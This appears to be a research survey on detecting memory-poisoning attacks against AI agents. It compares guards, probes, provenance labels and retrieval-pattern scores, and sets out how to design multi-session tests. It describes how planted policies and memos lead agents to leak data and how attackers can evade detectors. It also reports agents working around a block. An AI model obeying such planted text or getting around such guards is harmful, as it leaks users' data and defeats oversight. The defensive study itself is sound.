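Detectors can do extremely well when the text contains an explicit instruction. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a document gets an assistant to save a false memory about its user. As one defence, they had open models scan documents for inserted instructions and mark where each one began and ended.

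They inserted instructions from 20 templates into documents from three collections with 900 samples in total. Half the templates asked for a change to what the assistant remembers, and the other half were classic prompt injections.

| Scanner | Attacks flagged, range over three collections | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9–100% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 97.9–99.8% | 0% |
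| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8–88.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.5–85.5% | 0% |

The larger scanners could also locate the inserted passage. Gemma-4-26B did so in at least 95% of cases, which would let an operator remove it and keep the rest of the document. GPT-OSS-20B often detected an attack without locating the passage correctly, and its success rate for locating it was 64% to 75%.

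These results show what a general model can do with a suitable prompt and a strong signal. They provide little evidence about detecting false policies, because every attack contained an instruction that didn't belong in its document. The attacks also used fixed templates, so the scanner results don't cover the paper's main attack, whose wording an automated search improved over many rounds.

Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmless documents from ones with an inserted instruction. The best single-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model, using only 125 different documents. So a model's activations can contain usable evidence of an attack even if its written output never mentions one. Nobody appears to have tried this on planted policies. It would be a natural next step, because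 AprielGuard's weights are public, so researchers can inspect its activations.

### Filters that decide what to store

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that screen each entry before an agent stores it. Its benchmark has 1,227 attack cases at three levels. In the first, a single record is openly harmful. In the second, the harm is spread across several records that each look plausible. In the third, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises.

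The study measures how often the agent later gave the response the attacker wanted, which isn't a detection rate. An attack can fail because the filter blocked it, but also because the agent never retrieved it or ignored it. The table gives averages over ten models:

| Defence | What it receives | Single record | Spread across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
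| Perplexity filter | Text | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Prompt Guard | Text | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Language-model judge | Text, source label, summary of memory | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check | Text, trusted memories | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that such filters suppress openly harmful records but don't reliably suppress the other two kinds. More harm does remain from those two kinds after filtering, but dormant records also did far more harm before filtering. The language-model judge cut successful attacks by 73% for single records and 75% for dormant ones, so for that filter, at least, dormant records were no harder to stop.

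Prompt Guard is the most relevant row because it's a prompt-injection detector that receives only the text. It reduced successful attacks by 72% for single records and 54% for dormant ones. The researchers set its threshold at about 0.25, aiming to keep 85% of harmless memories. Discarding 15% of entries at random would have reduced single-record attacks by only about 15%, so Prompt Guard was responding to something in the text. Part of what it detected may be explicit instructions, since the paper's example of a dormant record contains one. The paper doesn't report results at a threshold of 0.5, so we don't know how much the lower threshold contributed.

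Prompt Guard's reduction was smallest, at 41%, where the harm was spread across several records. Even that figure may overstate how well it detects these attacks, because they need several records to work together and blocking one can stop the whole attack. A guard that inspects one harmless-looking record at a time has little to detect, as does a guard that receives a false policy without the rule it contradicts.

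The perplexity filter tests a cruder signal. It rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because attacks are expected to look odd. In this study, the filter barely reduced the attacks, while the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 94% to 61%. Many attacks didn't look odd, and ordinary technical notes full of addresses and settings were often less probable under the model than fluent false statements.

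Allowing filters to wrongly flag 15% of harmless memories is generous. At that rate a company would lose 1,500 of every 10,000 harmless entries, far more than at PromptArmor's rate of about 1% on MPBench. But the selection of cases probably made detection harder, because human reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidates outright. Most of these were single-record attacks, which were often too explicit, too easy to detect or unrealistic.

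### Newer detectors and harmless traffic

*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports autumn 2026 tests of current detectors on two agent benchmarks. Two detectors designed to screen the outside text that agents read, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, each found over 70% of the injections in both benchmarks, and the two Prompt Guard 2 models each found over half. All four produced almost no false positives but missed most injections unrelated to the user's task. The paper treats its detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who knew the detector would evade it more often.

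Prompt Guard 2's low false positive rate is surprising because a Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 71% of harmless workflows in ServiceNow's test. A likely reason is the format of the text, which the October paper found can change the false positive rate by itself. The paper recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs and comparing detectors at a fixed low false positive rate.

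*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested memory defences on harmless traffic only. A language-model check for anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), and text sanitization never fired. Because the test included no attacks, it can't show whether sanitization is precise or does almost nothing.

Neither paper tested false policies, and there appears to be no published test of a newer guard on them. The closest result is Karunanidhi's, in which a screening system missed every planted factual error. Karunanidhi doubts that a better detector of the same kind would help. But a policy is much longer than those errors, and its author makes many more choices about wording, scope and justification, some of which might reveal an attacker.

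### Scores on attacks and matched documents

To find out, researchers could take planted policies like Ahad and colleagues' and write a benign document to match each one in form, topic and length. For example, they might pair a planted policy that requires customer numbers in a board report with a genuine policy that specifies which identifiers a billing report must include. They would then record each guard's score for every document, not just its verdict.

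If the guard scored the attacks higher than their matches, that would suggest the threshold is the problem. If the scores overlapped completely, the guard should be retrained and tested on policies from different writers and different language models. An AUROC that rose well above 0.5 on those new texts would show that training had been the problem. If it stayed near 0.5 for several capable detectors, that would be good evidence that the text carries no usable signal, although a better detector could still find one.

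With 70 attacks and 70 matched documents, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a signal as strong as the one in MPBench. Measuring a low false positive rate takes more documents. Even a guard that flags nothing has to be tested on about 300 harmless documents before one can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 1%.

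## Whether origin, retrieval patterns and effects reveal more than the text

A stored document's text doesn't show who wrote it or when, which searches return it, or whether an agent behaves differently after reading it. Researchers have built detectors based on each of these properties.

### Replaying a task with and without the advice

*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines several of these signals. The detector screens "experiences", short lessons that an agent writes after one task and reads during later ones. If the earlier task included an attacker's text, the lesson may pass on the attacker's advice.

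To train the detector, the researchers needed to know which experiences cause harm. They found out by experiment:

1. They save the state of a task just before the agent would read the experience.
2. A language model rewrites the experience so that its instructions and recommendations become neutral descriptions. It applies the same rule to every experience, harmful or not.
3. The agent does the task from the saved state with the original version, and again with the neutral one.
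4. If an attack succeeds only with the original, the experience gets a label for attack risk. If the legitimate task succeeds only with the neutral version, it gets a label for task failure.

A majority vote over three such pairs, run with different random seeds, decides each label. A neural network learns to predict the labels without replay. Its input is a graph that links the experience to the current task, the past actions it came from, and the files those actions read or changed. The graph contains only information that exists before the agent reads the experience. The network outputs a probability for each kind of risk, and the larger is the score.

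In one example, a stored lesson recommends sending invoice records to an outside address, while the current task forbids sending billing data outside the company. PIGuard and Claude Opus 5.5 did not flag the lesson, but ExpGuard did. ExpGuard's input includes the task's constraints, so it could in principle score the same text differently when those constraints change, which no text-only guard can do.

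However, the labels cannot show the effect of a plain false fact, because the rewriting model returns an experience unchanged if it contains no instruction or recommendation. The wrong playlist counts that Karunanidhi planted, for example, would be the same in both replays, so any difference in outcome would be due to chance. The customer-number policy does contain an instruction, so this method could label it correctly.

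### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Chen and colleagues report two measures that don't depend on a guard's default threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too much for practical use, and guessing gives 0.5. Recall at a 10% false positive rate is the share of risky items that a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag one harmless item in ten, and guessing gives 10%.

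The table gives results on a benchmark built from the sleeper-memory attack of Pulipaka and colleagues. Each range covers three agent models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.64–0.69 | 22–29% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.66–0.71 | 25–31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with a few examples | 0.70–0.73 | 34–37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples | 0.76–0.79 | 43–46% |
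| Classifier on the experience text only | 0.82–0.84 | 52–57% |
| ExpGuard | 0.91–0.92 | 72–73% |

The two prompt-injection detectors are weak but clearly better than guessing, so the text of these entries does carry some signal.

The text-only classifier is the most informative comparison. It is a small network on top of a general text encoder, presumably trained on the same replay labels, and it has no access to the graph. It closes more than half of the gap between PIGuard and ExpGuard, which supports the view that guards lack the right training. Adding the task and history raises recall by another 15 to 22 percentage points.

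That pattern doesn't hold on CIK-Bench, a set of attacks on the OpenClaw assistant. PIGuard's recall there was 50% to 57%, and the text-only classifier's was 41% to 46%. ExpGuard still had the highest recall, at 69% to 71%.

The exact links in the graph seem to matter less than the extra information. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the links between past events, AUROC on the sleeper-memory benchmark fell from 0.909 to 0.881 for one agent model, still above the text-only classifier's 0.843 with the same agent.

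The comparison favours ExpGuard in one respect, because its training labels and the test labels come from the same replay procedure. PIGuard was trained for a different task, recognising injected instructions. Under the replay labels, a planted entry that fails to influence the agent counts as harmless, and bad advice can count as risky even without malicious intent.

A false positive rate of 10% is also high for everyday use. About 11% of one agent's experiences were risky. Out of 1,000 of that agent's experiences, ExpGuard would flag about 80 of the 111 risky ones and about 89 of the harmless ones. To limit the harm from false alarms, ExpGuard has a language model rewrite a flagged experience up to three times, and withholds the experience only if its score stays too high.

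For use in running agents, the researchers chose thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093, depending on the benchmark. Higher thresholds let more attacks through and also reduced the number of tasks completed. The chosen thresholds are far below the effective 0.5 of a guard that only prints a label. (At a threshold of 0.99, attacks on one benchmark, AppWorld, succeeded 69% of the time. That is more than with no defence at all, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

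### Removing documents one at a time

Ahad and colleagues use a similar comparison to investigate harm after it has occurred. Their method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, first confirms that the agents still break the rule. It then removes stored documents one at a time, starting with those that searches return most often, and reruns the agents, restoring each document before removing the next. It identifies the first document whose removal stops the violation as the cause. Each step uses a majority vote over three runs.

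The method traced 21 of 24 attacks to the planted document and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. A 25th attack didn't count because the violation did not recur. With so few harmless scenarios, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

The three misses all involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. The agent kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary accumulated over earlier sessions, from which the agent produced the identifiers without the document. Two planted documents with the same false rule would cause a similar problem, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

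The reported figures come from the last of six runs, and the researchers adjusted the procedure between runs. They had set three criteria: at least 80% of attacks traced, fewer than 10% false alarms, and a significant advantage over an existing method. They describe the sixth run as the first to meet all three. But according to their table, the second, third and fourth runs also met the first two, and the existing method traced no attacks, so those runs appear to have met the third as well.

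Choosing the last run probably didn't inflate the detection rate much. All six runs traced between 76% and 84% of the 25 attacks, though two raised one false alarm each.

Unlike a guard, this method doesn't depend on whether a policy looks genuine. But it requires someone to already know that the report breaks a rule. It can also be slow, because a store of 91 documents could require up to 276 runs of the whole system.

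### Documents that too many searches return

The second defence looks for an unusual retrieval pattern. An attacker who wants to influence all three agents needs a document that all three searches return, while Ahad and colleagues expect a genuine policy to turn up for one kind of search at most. They score each document $m$ by how different the queries that return it are:

$$\text{WRC}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|(|Q|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(q_i, q_j)\, \mathbf{1}[m \text{ returned for both } q_i \text{ and } q_j]$$

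Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $d$ is the cosine distance between two query embeddings. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. With three queries, the score is the average distance over the three pairs, and a pair counts as zero unless both queries retrieve the document.

The scores separated planted from genuine documents perfectly. All 18 planted documents scored 1.485 or 1.544, and all eight genuine ones scored 0. But the formula can't produce 1.544. For three vectors of length 1,

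$$|q_1+q_2+q_3|^2 = 3 + 2(\cos_{12}+\cos_{13}+\cos_{23}) \ge 0,$$

so the average cosine is at least −0.5 and the average distance is at most 1.5. The researchers may have added up the three distances without dividing by three. That would not change the ranking, so the separation could still be real.

The small sample is a more serious limit. The method raised no false alarms on eight genuine documents, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31%. A company's main data-protection policy might well be relevant to several kinds of search, and the method would then flag it.

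The chosen threshold, 1.4848, would also miss some of the study's own attacks. Of the 37 documents that the appendix lists individually, 13 turned up for only two of the three queries. Only one pair of queries counts towards their scores, which must therefore be far below the threshold. Each still caused one of the three agents to break the rule. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also flag any genuine document that two searches return.

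Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid this detector without weakening the attack. They tested 25 rewritten documents, and none scored below the threshold while keeping its full effect. The drop in score correlated with the drop in effect at 0.858. In earlier runs the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, and they had replaced one document that distorted it. They acknowledge that an attacker could plant several narrow documents, each aimed at a different agent.

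An attack that uses several documents may leave another kind of pattern. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks whether the entries a search returns share a writer, a time of arrival and a context tag such as a session name. Its detector ignores the text and caught 99% of coordinated attacks, while a language model that judged each entry caught 38% on average. Together, the two had a false positive rate of 9.6%.

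An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it. Recall of the combined system fell to 73% when the attacker used different writers, to 87% when the attacker spread out the entries' arrival times, and to 47% when the attacker disguised all three features. The method needs at least two planted entries in the same search result, so Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks that use a single document, such as those in Ahad and colleagues' study.

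### Labels attached at upload

The third defence addresses the loss of provenance directly. When someone uploads a document from outside, the system stores the label "external" with it in the database. When an agent later retrieves a document with this label, the system removes any instructions about data fields from it.

The label was still there in all 55 demonstrations, but the attack didn't always stop:

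| Test | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Financial documents, all agent models | 24 of 24 |
| Health records, Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 7 |
| Health records, OLMo-2-7B | 6 of 8 |
| Health records, Mistral-7B | 1 of 8 |
| Health records, gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 8 |

For the last two models, Ahad and colleagues report that the filter worked as designed but that the agents inferred the identifiers from the vocabulary of earlier health reports. The results in the table add up to 38 of 55 attacks blocked, or 69%. The paper's headline figure of 97% comes from another test with 110 combinations of document and model, and Ahad and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures.

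The label can also disappear when an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary, because the system treats the summary as internal. Attackers could reword the obligation so that the filter misses it. The filter also applies to every external document, so it could remove a genuine requirement from an outside auditor.

### Ranking memories by origin

Instead of deleting text, a memory system can rank untrusted text lower. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, the memory system he helps build, using the 360 false memories that its content screening had missed. Aegis adds a bonus for trusted origin to a memory's similarity score. The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text, so an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one, other things being equal, only if

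$$\text{its advantage in similarity} > \frac{0.7 \times w_{\text{trust}}}{w_{\text{similarity}}}.$$

At the default weights (0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity), the required advantage is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raise the requirement to 0.544. The agent's accuracy on the memory benchmark was:

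| Contents of the memory | No trust bonus | Default weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories are the only untrusted text | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and much harmless untrusted text | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the answers are in untrusted text | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The last row is the main argument against this defence. With the higher trust weight, the search returned none of the memories that contained the answers, for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually admitted that it didn't know, which is better than repeating a false fact, but the memory was nearly useless. The 70.0% in the second row also makes the defence look better than it is, because the untrusted text there never contained an answer, so filtering it out only removed distractions.

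Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of bonus has no usable setting. He tested only two weights, so one between them might work better, although his arithmetic suggests the useful range would be narrow. Even with the higher weight, false memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the first test. He proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested this.

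All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Karunanidhi cites a 2026 paper in which Yedidel Louck argues that attackers can make text appear trusted by having the agent summarise it or a trusted tool repeat it. Louck proposes setting the origin permanently when the text is first written.

### Logs of tool calls

An operator could also ignore the contents of memory and monitor what the agent does. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests a detector that receives only the names, order and times of an agent's tool calls. In the attack, a poisoned memory tells the agent to send emails to an outside address. The agent has to look up that address before sending anything, so a memory lookup followed by an email is a possible warning sign.

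Leong trained the detector on eight models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. For six models, it separated successful attacks from failed ones perfectly. It failed completely for qwq:32b, which had found the address through a document search after a defence disabled the memory lookup. The detector also failed for two other models, because one often looked up harmless facts in sessions where the attack failed, and the other looked up the attacker's rule but refused to follow it.

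The same limit applies when the software adds memories to the agent's context automatically, as Hermes does. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the warning sign appeared in all 39 successful attacks that used a retrieval tool and in none of the 57 where the software supplied the text. A company could close this gap by also logging the software's own retrievals. ExpGuard has a similar limit because it runs only when the agent explicitly requests an experience.

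False alarms are the bigger problem. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then sends an email produces the same sequence as the attack. In tests with 13 models, the detector flagged 25% to 58% of harmless sessions. If one session in 100 were an attack, at least 96% of alerts would be false. Checking for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company, and combining the two checks still flagged 45% of them.

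An earlier version of the paper recommended the warning sign as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice and now states that the sign is not a deployable detector. The sign would do no better on the customer-number policy, because agents that follow a genuine policy also search the store and then write a report.

### Conflicting results for A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard compares a memory with related ones and checks whether they lead to the same reasoning. In Ahad and colleagues' test, it blocked legitimate documents more often than planted ones, so a flag from it was no evidence of an attack. They attribute this to validators tuned to openly adversarial wording. That could explain why it missed planted documents, but not why it blocked genuine regulatory documents, which contain no such wording. A store of policies may have only one document for each rule, which would leave a genuine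 rule with little support from related memories.

A-MemGuard did much better in Chen and colleagues' tests on running agents. The table gives the success rate of an adapted sleeper-memory attack, with the share of legitimate tasks completed in brackets:

| Defence | STATE-Bench | AppWorld | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% (30.6%) | 52.7% (38.1%) | 71.6% (18.5%) |
| PIGuard | 50.3% (36.3%) | 46.1% (44.2%) | 63.8% (25.7%) |
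| A-MemGuard | 17.2% (58.6%) | 29.1% (57.4%) | 20.3% (54.9%) |
| ExpGuard | 14.4% (63.8%) | 26.5% (59.9%) | 17.5% (61.2%) |

ExpGuard was only about three percentage points better than A-MemGuard at stopping the attack. It delayed each task by an average of 9.7 seconds, compared with 13.2 for A-MemGuard and 0.7 for PIGuard.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues tested lessons about how to do a task, which other stored lessons can contradict, and they measured task completion only during attacks. Stopping an attack raises task completion even if the defence also discards useful memories. The paper reports no results for the same tasks with a clean memory, so it is unknown how much either defence would reduce performance when a company isn't under attack.

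## How to design a multi-session test that separates the explanations

Researchers can test whether a guard separates planted policies from genuine ones by comparing its scores on them, without running an agent. But this wouldn't show whether an agent would have stored a planted policy, retrieved it weeks later and acted on it, so a company couldn't use it to estimate how many harmful attacks the guard would catch. A multi-session test follows each planted document through all of these stages and records the guard's scores along the way. Several studies from 2026 contain parts of such a test, and some of their mistakes are as useful for designing one as their results.

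### Getting the planted text to the agent and the guard

The test starts with a written statement of what the attacker can do. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear one for an email assistant. The attacker writes the sender name, subject and body of an incoming email, and knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. The attacker can't change the user's requests or edit the memory directly, and gets no feedback except the stolen data.

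In the customer-number example, the attacker would be someone who can upload documents but can't delete any or read the finished reports. The researchers also have to decide in advance whether the attacker knows which guard the company uses, because an attacker who knows can tune a document to evade it.

The planted text then has to enter through a channel that the agent reads. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports an early test that failed to do this. The attack was a false compliance memo that told agents to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In a first screening of 21 commercial models, no data reached the attacker in any of 210 runs, but the document store was empty, so the agents had never received the memo. Once the store contained it, three Gemini models that had looked resistant sent data to the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs.

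A guard in the wrong place produces the same kind of false zero. Two of Leong's defences inspected only the user's request, while the memo arrived through a document search, so neither had any effect in 360 runs. For every check, the test should log the exact text the guard received and whether any of it was planted. Checks without planted text should be counted separately, not as misses.

### What the agent writes down

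An agent that keeps its own notes has to write them during the test, so that a guard at retrieval receives the agent's paraphrase.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) checks whether planted text was stored in five memory systems. After the session in which the agent reads the text, a language model searches the memory and records whether it found an exact copy, a rewording with the same meaning, a fragment or nothing. Four of the systems stored some version in 98% to 99% of runs. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, did so in 61%.

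A log showing that the agent saved something doesn't show that it stored the attack. In Leong's tests, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the save tool in 6 to 10 of 10 runs but never stored the attacker's address. Three Claude models sometimes stored the address as part of a security warning. If the test only searched for the address, it would count a guard's flag on one of those warnings as a correct detection, although the entry is harmless and probably useful.

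Reading the stored text also exposes software faults. An earlier version of Leong's test had a bug that saved only a label and discarded the attacker's rule. GPT-5.1 sent the attacker nothing in 10 runs with the bug, but the attack succeeded in all 10 runs without it.

### Harmless sessions before and after

Harmless sessions add ordinary memories that compete with the planted entry, and they separate the planting from the harm. Existing results suggest that it matters whether these sessions come before or after the planting.

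Das and colleagues ran up to 100 harmless sessions after the injection. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests at the end, depending on the type of memory. Yang and colleagues instead filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the injection. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted fell in all five systems, including from about 15% to zero in Letta.

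Sunil and colleagues attacked a health-records agent, and the attack mostly failed once the memory held six genuine records. They also reported how often the injection itself succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, that rate fell from 100% to 27%, which they attribute to the genuine records crowding out the poisoned ones in the search. With Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed near 100% while the attack's success rate fell to zero, apparently because the model followed the correct examples instead. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper describes 50 attack prompts but reports rates of 6.67% and 26.67%, which can't come from 50 tests (they would fit 1 and 4 out of 15).

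A test that starts with an empty memory could therefore overstate the danger to a company with years of stored documents. The test should also vary the order of the harmless sessions. When Das and colleagues shuffled these sessions over 20 trials, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for one type of memory and 33 for another.

The test also needs a control run with clean memory over the same number of sessions, since an agent's behaviour can change without any attack. *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of office assistants with eight memory designs, found that the same agent's safety profile can change substantially as its memory grows, even on the same data. But in Ahad and colleagues' clean-memory runs, violations became slightly less common over time. The direction of the change evidently depends on the system, so researchers have to measure it.

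After the first session, the planted text should reach the agent only through its memory. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the document store during a harmless session and could reread the planted memo, so memory alone may not explain why the attack lasted. If the agent keeps its own notes, removing the memo from the store after the first session prevents this.

### A trigger that gives the agent a chance to do harm

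The last session must contain an ordinary request that should bring back the planted text and that gives the agent an opportunity to carry out the harmful action. Leong first asked agents to draft a project email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but this wasn't evidence of resistance because together they sent only one email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agents to send the email, the attack succeeded in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

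Where possible, researchers should use a fixed rule to decide whether harm occurred. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only if all the personal data in the user's message appears in an email to the attacker. For the customer-number policy, researchers could fill the company's database with invented numbers and search each board report for them. A report that only repeated the false policy would not count as a leak. When a harm leaves no text to search for, a language model can judge whether it occurred, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

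Several memories may be in the context when harm occurs. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example from airline booking in which one retrieved memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while a normal-looking one introduces a malicious payment address. Replaying the task once per memory, each time with a different memory neutralised, identifies which one caused the harm.

### Guards that record but do not block

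During the main run, the guards should record their scores without blocking anything. If a guard blocks a planted document at ingestion, the researchers never learn whether the agent would have retrieved and obeyed it, so they can't tell whether the detection prevented any harm.

Saving the text from every checkpoint also lets researchers run any number of guards on it later, with different inputs and thresholds, without running the agents again. All the guards then classify the same texts, whereas separate runs with and without a defence can produce different ones. For one model in Leong's study, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% with a defence in place, but the two sets of runs had already diverged in the first session, before the defence did anything, so Leong draws no conclusion from the drop.

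The log should distinguish errors from "safe" verdicts. One of Leong's guards, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, let a document pass whenever the model timed out or gave an unreadable answer. It never flagged the memo in 360 runs, and its explanation for passing it was always empty. Leong suspects the model was too small for the task, which is plausible, but a log of its raw answers would help rule out a technical fault.

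Running a guard in record-only mode doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent, because agents sometimes find a way around a block. Leong tested this by removing the tool that agents use to read their memory. That stopped the attack for most models, but Mistral Large 3 searched the document store, found the original memo and sent data to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. Repeating a smaller version of the test with blocking switched on would show whether agents get around the guard.

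The second run can also measure how much useful work is lost, though an average may hide a large loss on one kind of task. For example, one of Das and colleagues' defences stores only the user's own messages. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable conversation history, most kinds of task still worked, but success at recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

### One guard, three detection rates

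Suppose researchers plant 400 documents. The agents write 200 of them into memory, later searches retrieve 120 of those 200, and 60 of those 120 lead to a harmful report. The guard flags 20 of the 400 documents at ingestion, and 3 of those 20 are among the 60 that cause harm. At output, it flags 6 harmful reports, all from documents it had not flagged at ingestion.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Detection rate |
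|---|---|---|
| Planted documents flagged at ingestion | 20/400 | 5% |
| Harmful cases flagged at ingestion | 3/60 | 5% |
| Harmful cases flagged at output | 6/60 | 10% |
| Harmful cases flagged at either checkpoint | 9/60 | 15% |

All four calculations are correct, so a paper that reports "a detection rate of 10%" also needs to state which calculation it used. The two rates of 5% are equal by coincidence. If 12 of the 20 flagged documents had been harmful, the guard would still have flagged 5% of planted documents, but 20% of the harmful cases.

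For a company that screens at both points, 15% is the most relevant figure. It needs to be accompanied by a false positive rate calculated the same way, because a harmless document is also screened twice and can be flagged either time.

The example also shows that blocking too early loses information. If the guard blocked the 20 documents at ingestion, 57 harmful reports would remain. The researchers would calculate an output detection rate of 6/57, or 10.5%, and could not tell that three of the blocked documents were dangerous.

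The number of harmful cases depends on the agent and its memory as well as on the attack. Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6-Luna, before they tuned the attacks, show how much the stages can differ:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the planted text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Harm in tasks that retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% |
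| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% |

A-MEM and Graphiti stored the planted text about equally often, but Graphiti's searches return short facts about relationships and can leave out the full record of a session. An ingestion guard would receive the same texts in both systems, but more of its misses would be harmless with Graphiti. A detection rate per harmful case therefore applies only to one combination of guard, agent and memory system, and should be reported with the counts for every stage.

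### Five comparisons

A more accurate detection rate still wouldn't explain why a guard misses an attack. For that, the researchers need pairs of conditions that differ in one respect. The three explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | The text carries no signal | The guard lacked training, input or the rule | The test produced the zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted policies and matched benign documents | Scores overlap, even after retraining | Scores separate after retraining | Scores separate without retraining |
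| With and without provenance | Only provenance separates the groups | A retrained guard can separate them without it | The original guard can separate them without it |
| With and without the company's rule | The rule helps, but at ingestion genuine rule changes also raise alarms | The rule greatly improves detection, especially at output | The guard detects attacks without the rule |
| Correct and wrong input slot | No flags in either | Flags only in the correct slot | Flags only in the correct slot |
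| Blunt commands and policy wording | Flags only on the commands | Few flags on either until the guard has the rule | Flags on both in a fresh sample |

The input slot can't separate the last two explanations, because putting a document in the wrong slot means both that the guard is missing an input and that the test is faulty. Putting a blunt command in each slot as a positive control can still rule out a simple mistake by confirming which verdict covers which text.

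The test needs harmless documents from outside, such as an auditor's requirements, and some attacks uploaded through a real employee's account. If every attack came from outside and every harmless document came from the compliance office, a guard could score perfectly by using the provenance label and ignoring the policy.

Adding any text to a guard's input might change its scores, so a control version should contain an unrelated rule of similar length. The harmless documents should include genuine rule changes.

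Researchers should set the guard's threshold separately in each condition so that the false positive rate is the same in all of them. Otherwise, extra information could appear to improve detection when it only makes the guard flag more inputs of every kind.

Each explanation may be right for some of the documents. For each planted policy, the researchers could record the least help a guard needs to catch it: none, retraining, the company's rule, or provenance. Guards may miss some policies in every condition. These records would break down the misses by the help needed, which is more useful than choosing one explanation for all of them.

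Leong gives a limited example of how changing the guard can change the result. Two small language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, never flagged the false memo. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials and flagged none of the 50 harmless documents they received. So the memo's text contained a detectable signal that the smaller guards missed.

The larger models also had a different prompt and output format, so size alone may not explain their results. All 50 trials used the same memo, while the harmless documents came from a set of ten. Zero false alarms on ten documents is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The memo also names an outside email address, a clue that the customer-number policy lacks.

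### How many documents the test needs

If a guard flags none of 299 independent documents, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate falls below 1%. The bound was 4.2% for Ahad and colleagues' 70 documents. If the guard flags one document, the test needs 473 to get the bound below 1%. To make the same claim about harmful cases, the researchers need 299 documents that cause harm. In the example above, only 60 of 400 did, so they would have to plant about 2,000.

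Comparing two conditions on the same documents is more efficient, because each document is its own control. Only documents whose verdict changes provide evidence. Six changes, all in the same direction, are the minimum for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If provenance raised a guard's detection rate from zero to 5%, 300 documents would produce about 15 changes, which is more than enough. If it raised the rate to 1%, they would produce about three, and the test would probably miss the improvement. Leong, who used 40 runs per condition to look for large effects, calculates that the chance of detecting a difference between 0% and 10% was 21%.

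Repeated checks of one document add much less than new documents do. If each document goes through $m$ checks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 300 documents, five checks each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,500 checks give about as much information as 357 independent ones. Repeated runs of the agent on the same test case can be correlated too. Das and colleagues average each success rate over 60 runs, which consist of 20 test cases with three random seeds each. Zero successes in 60 independent runs would put the true rate below about 5%, but zero in 20 cases only puts it below 14%.

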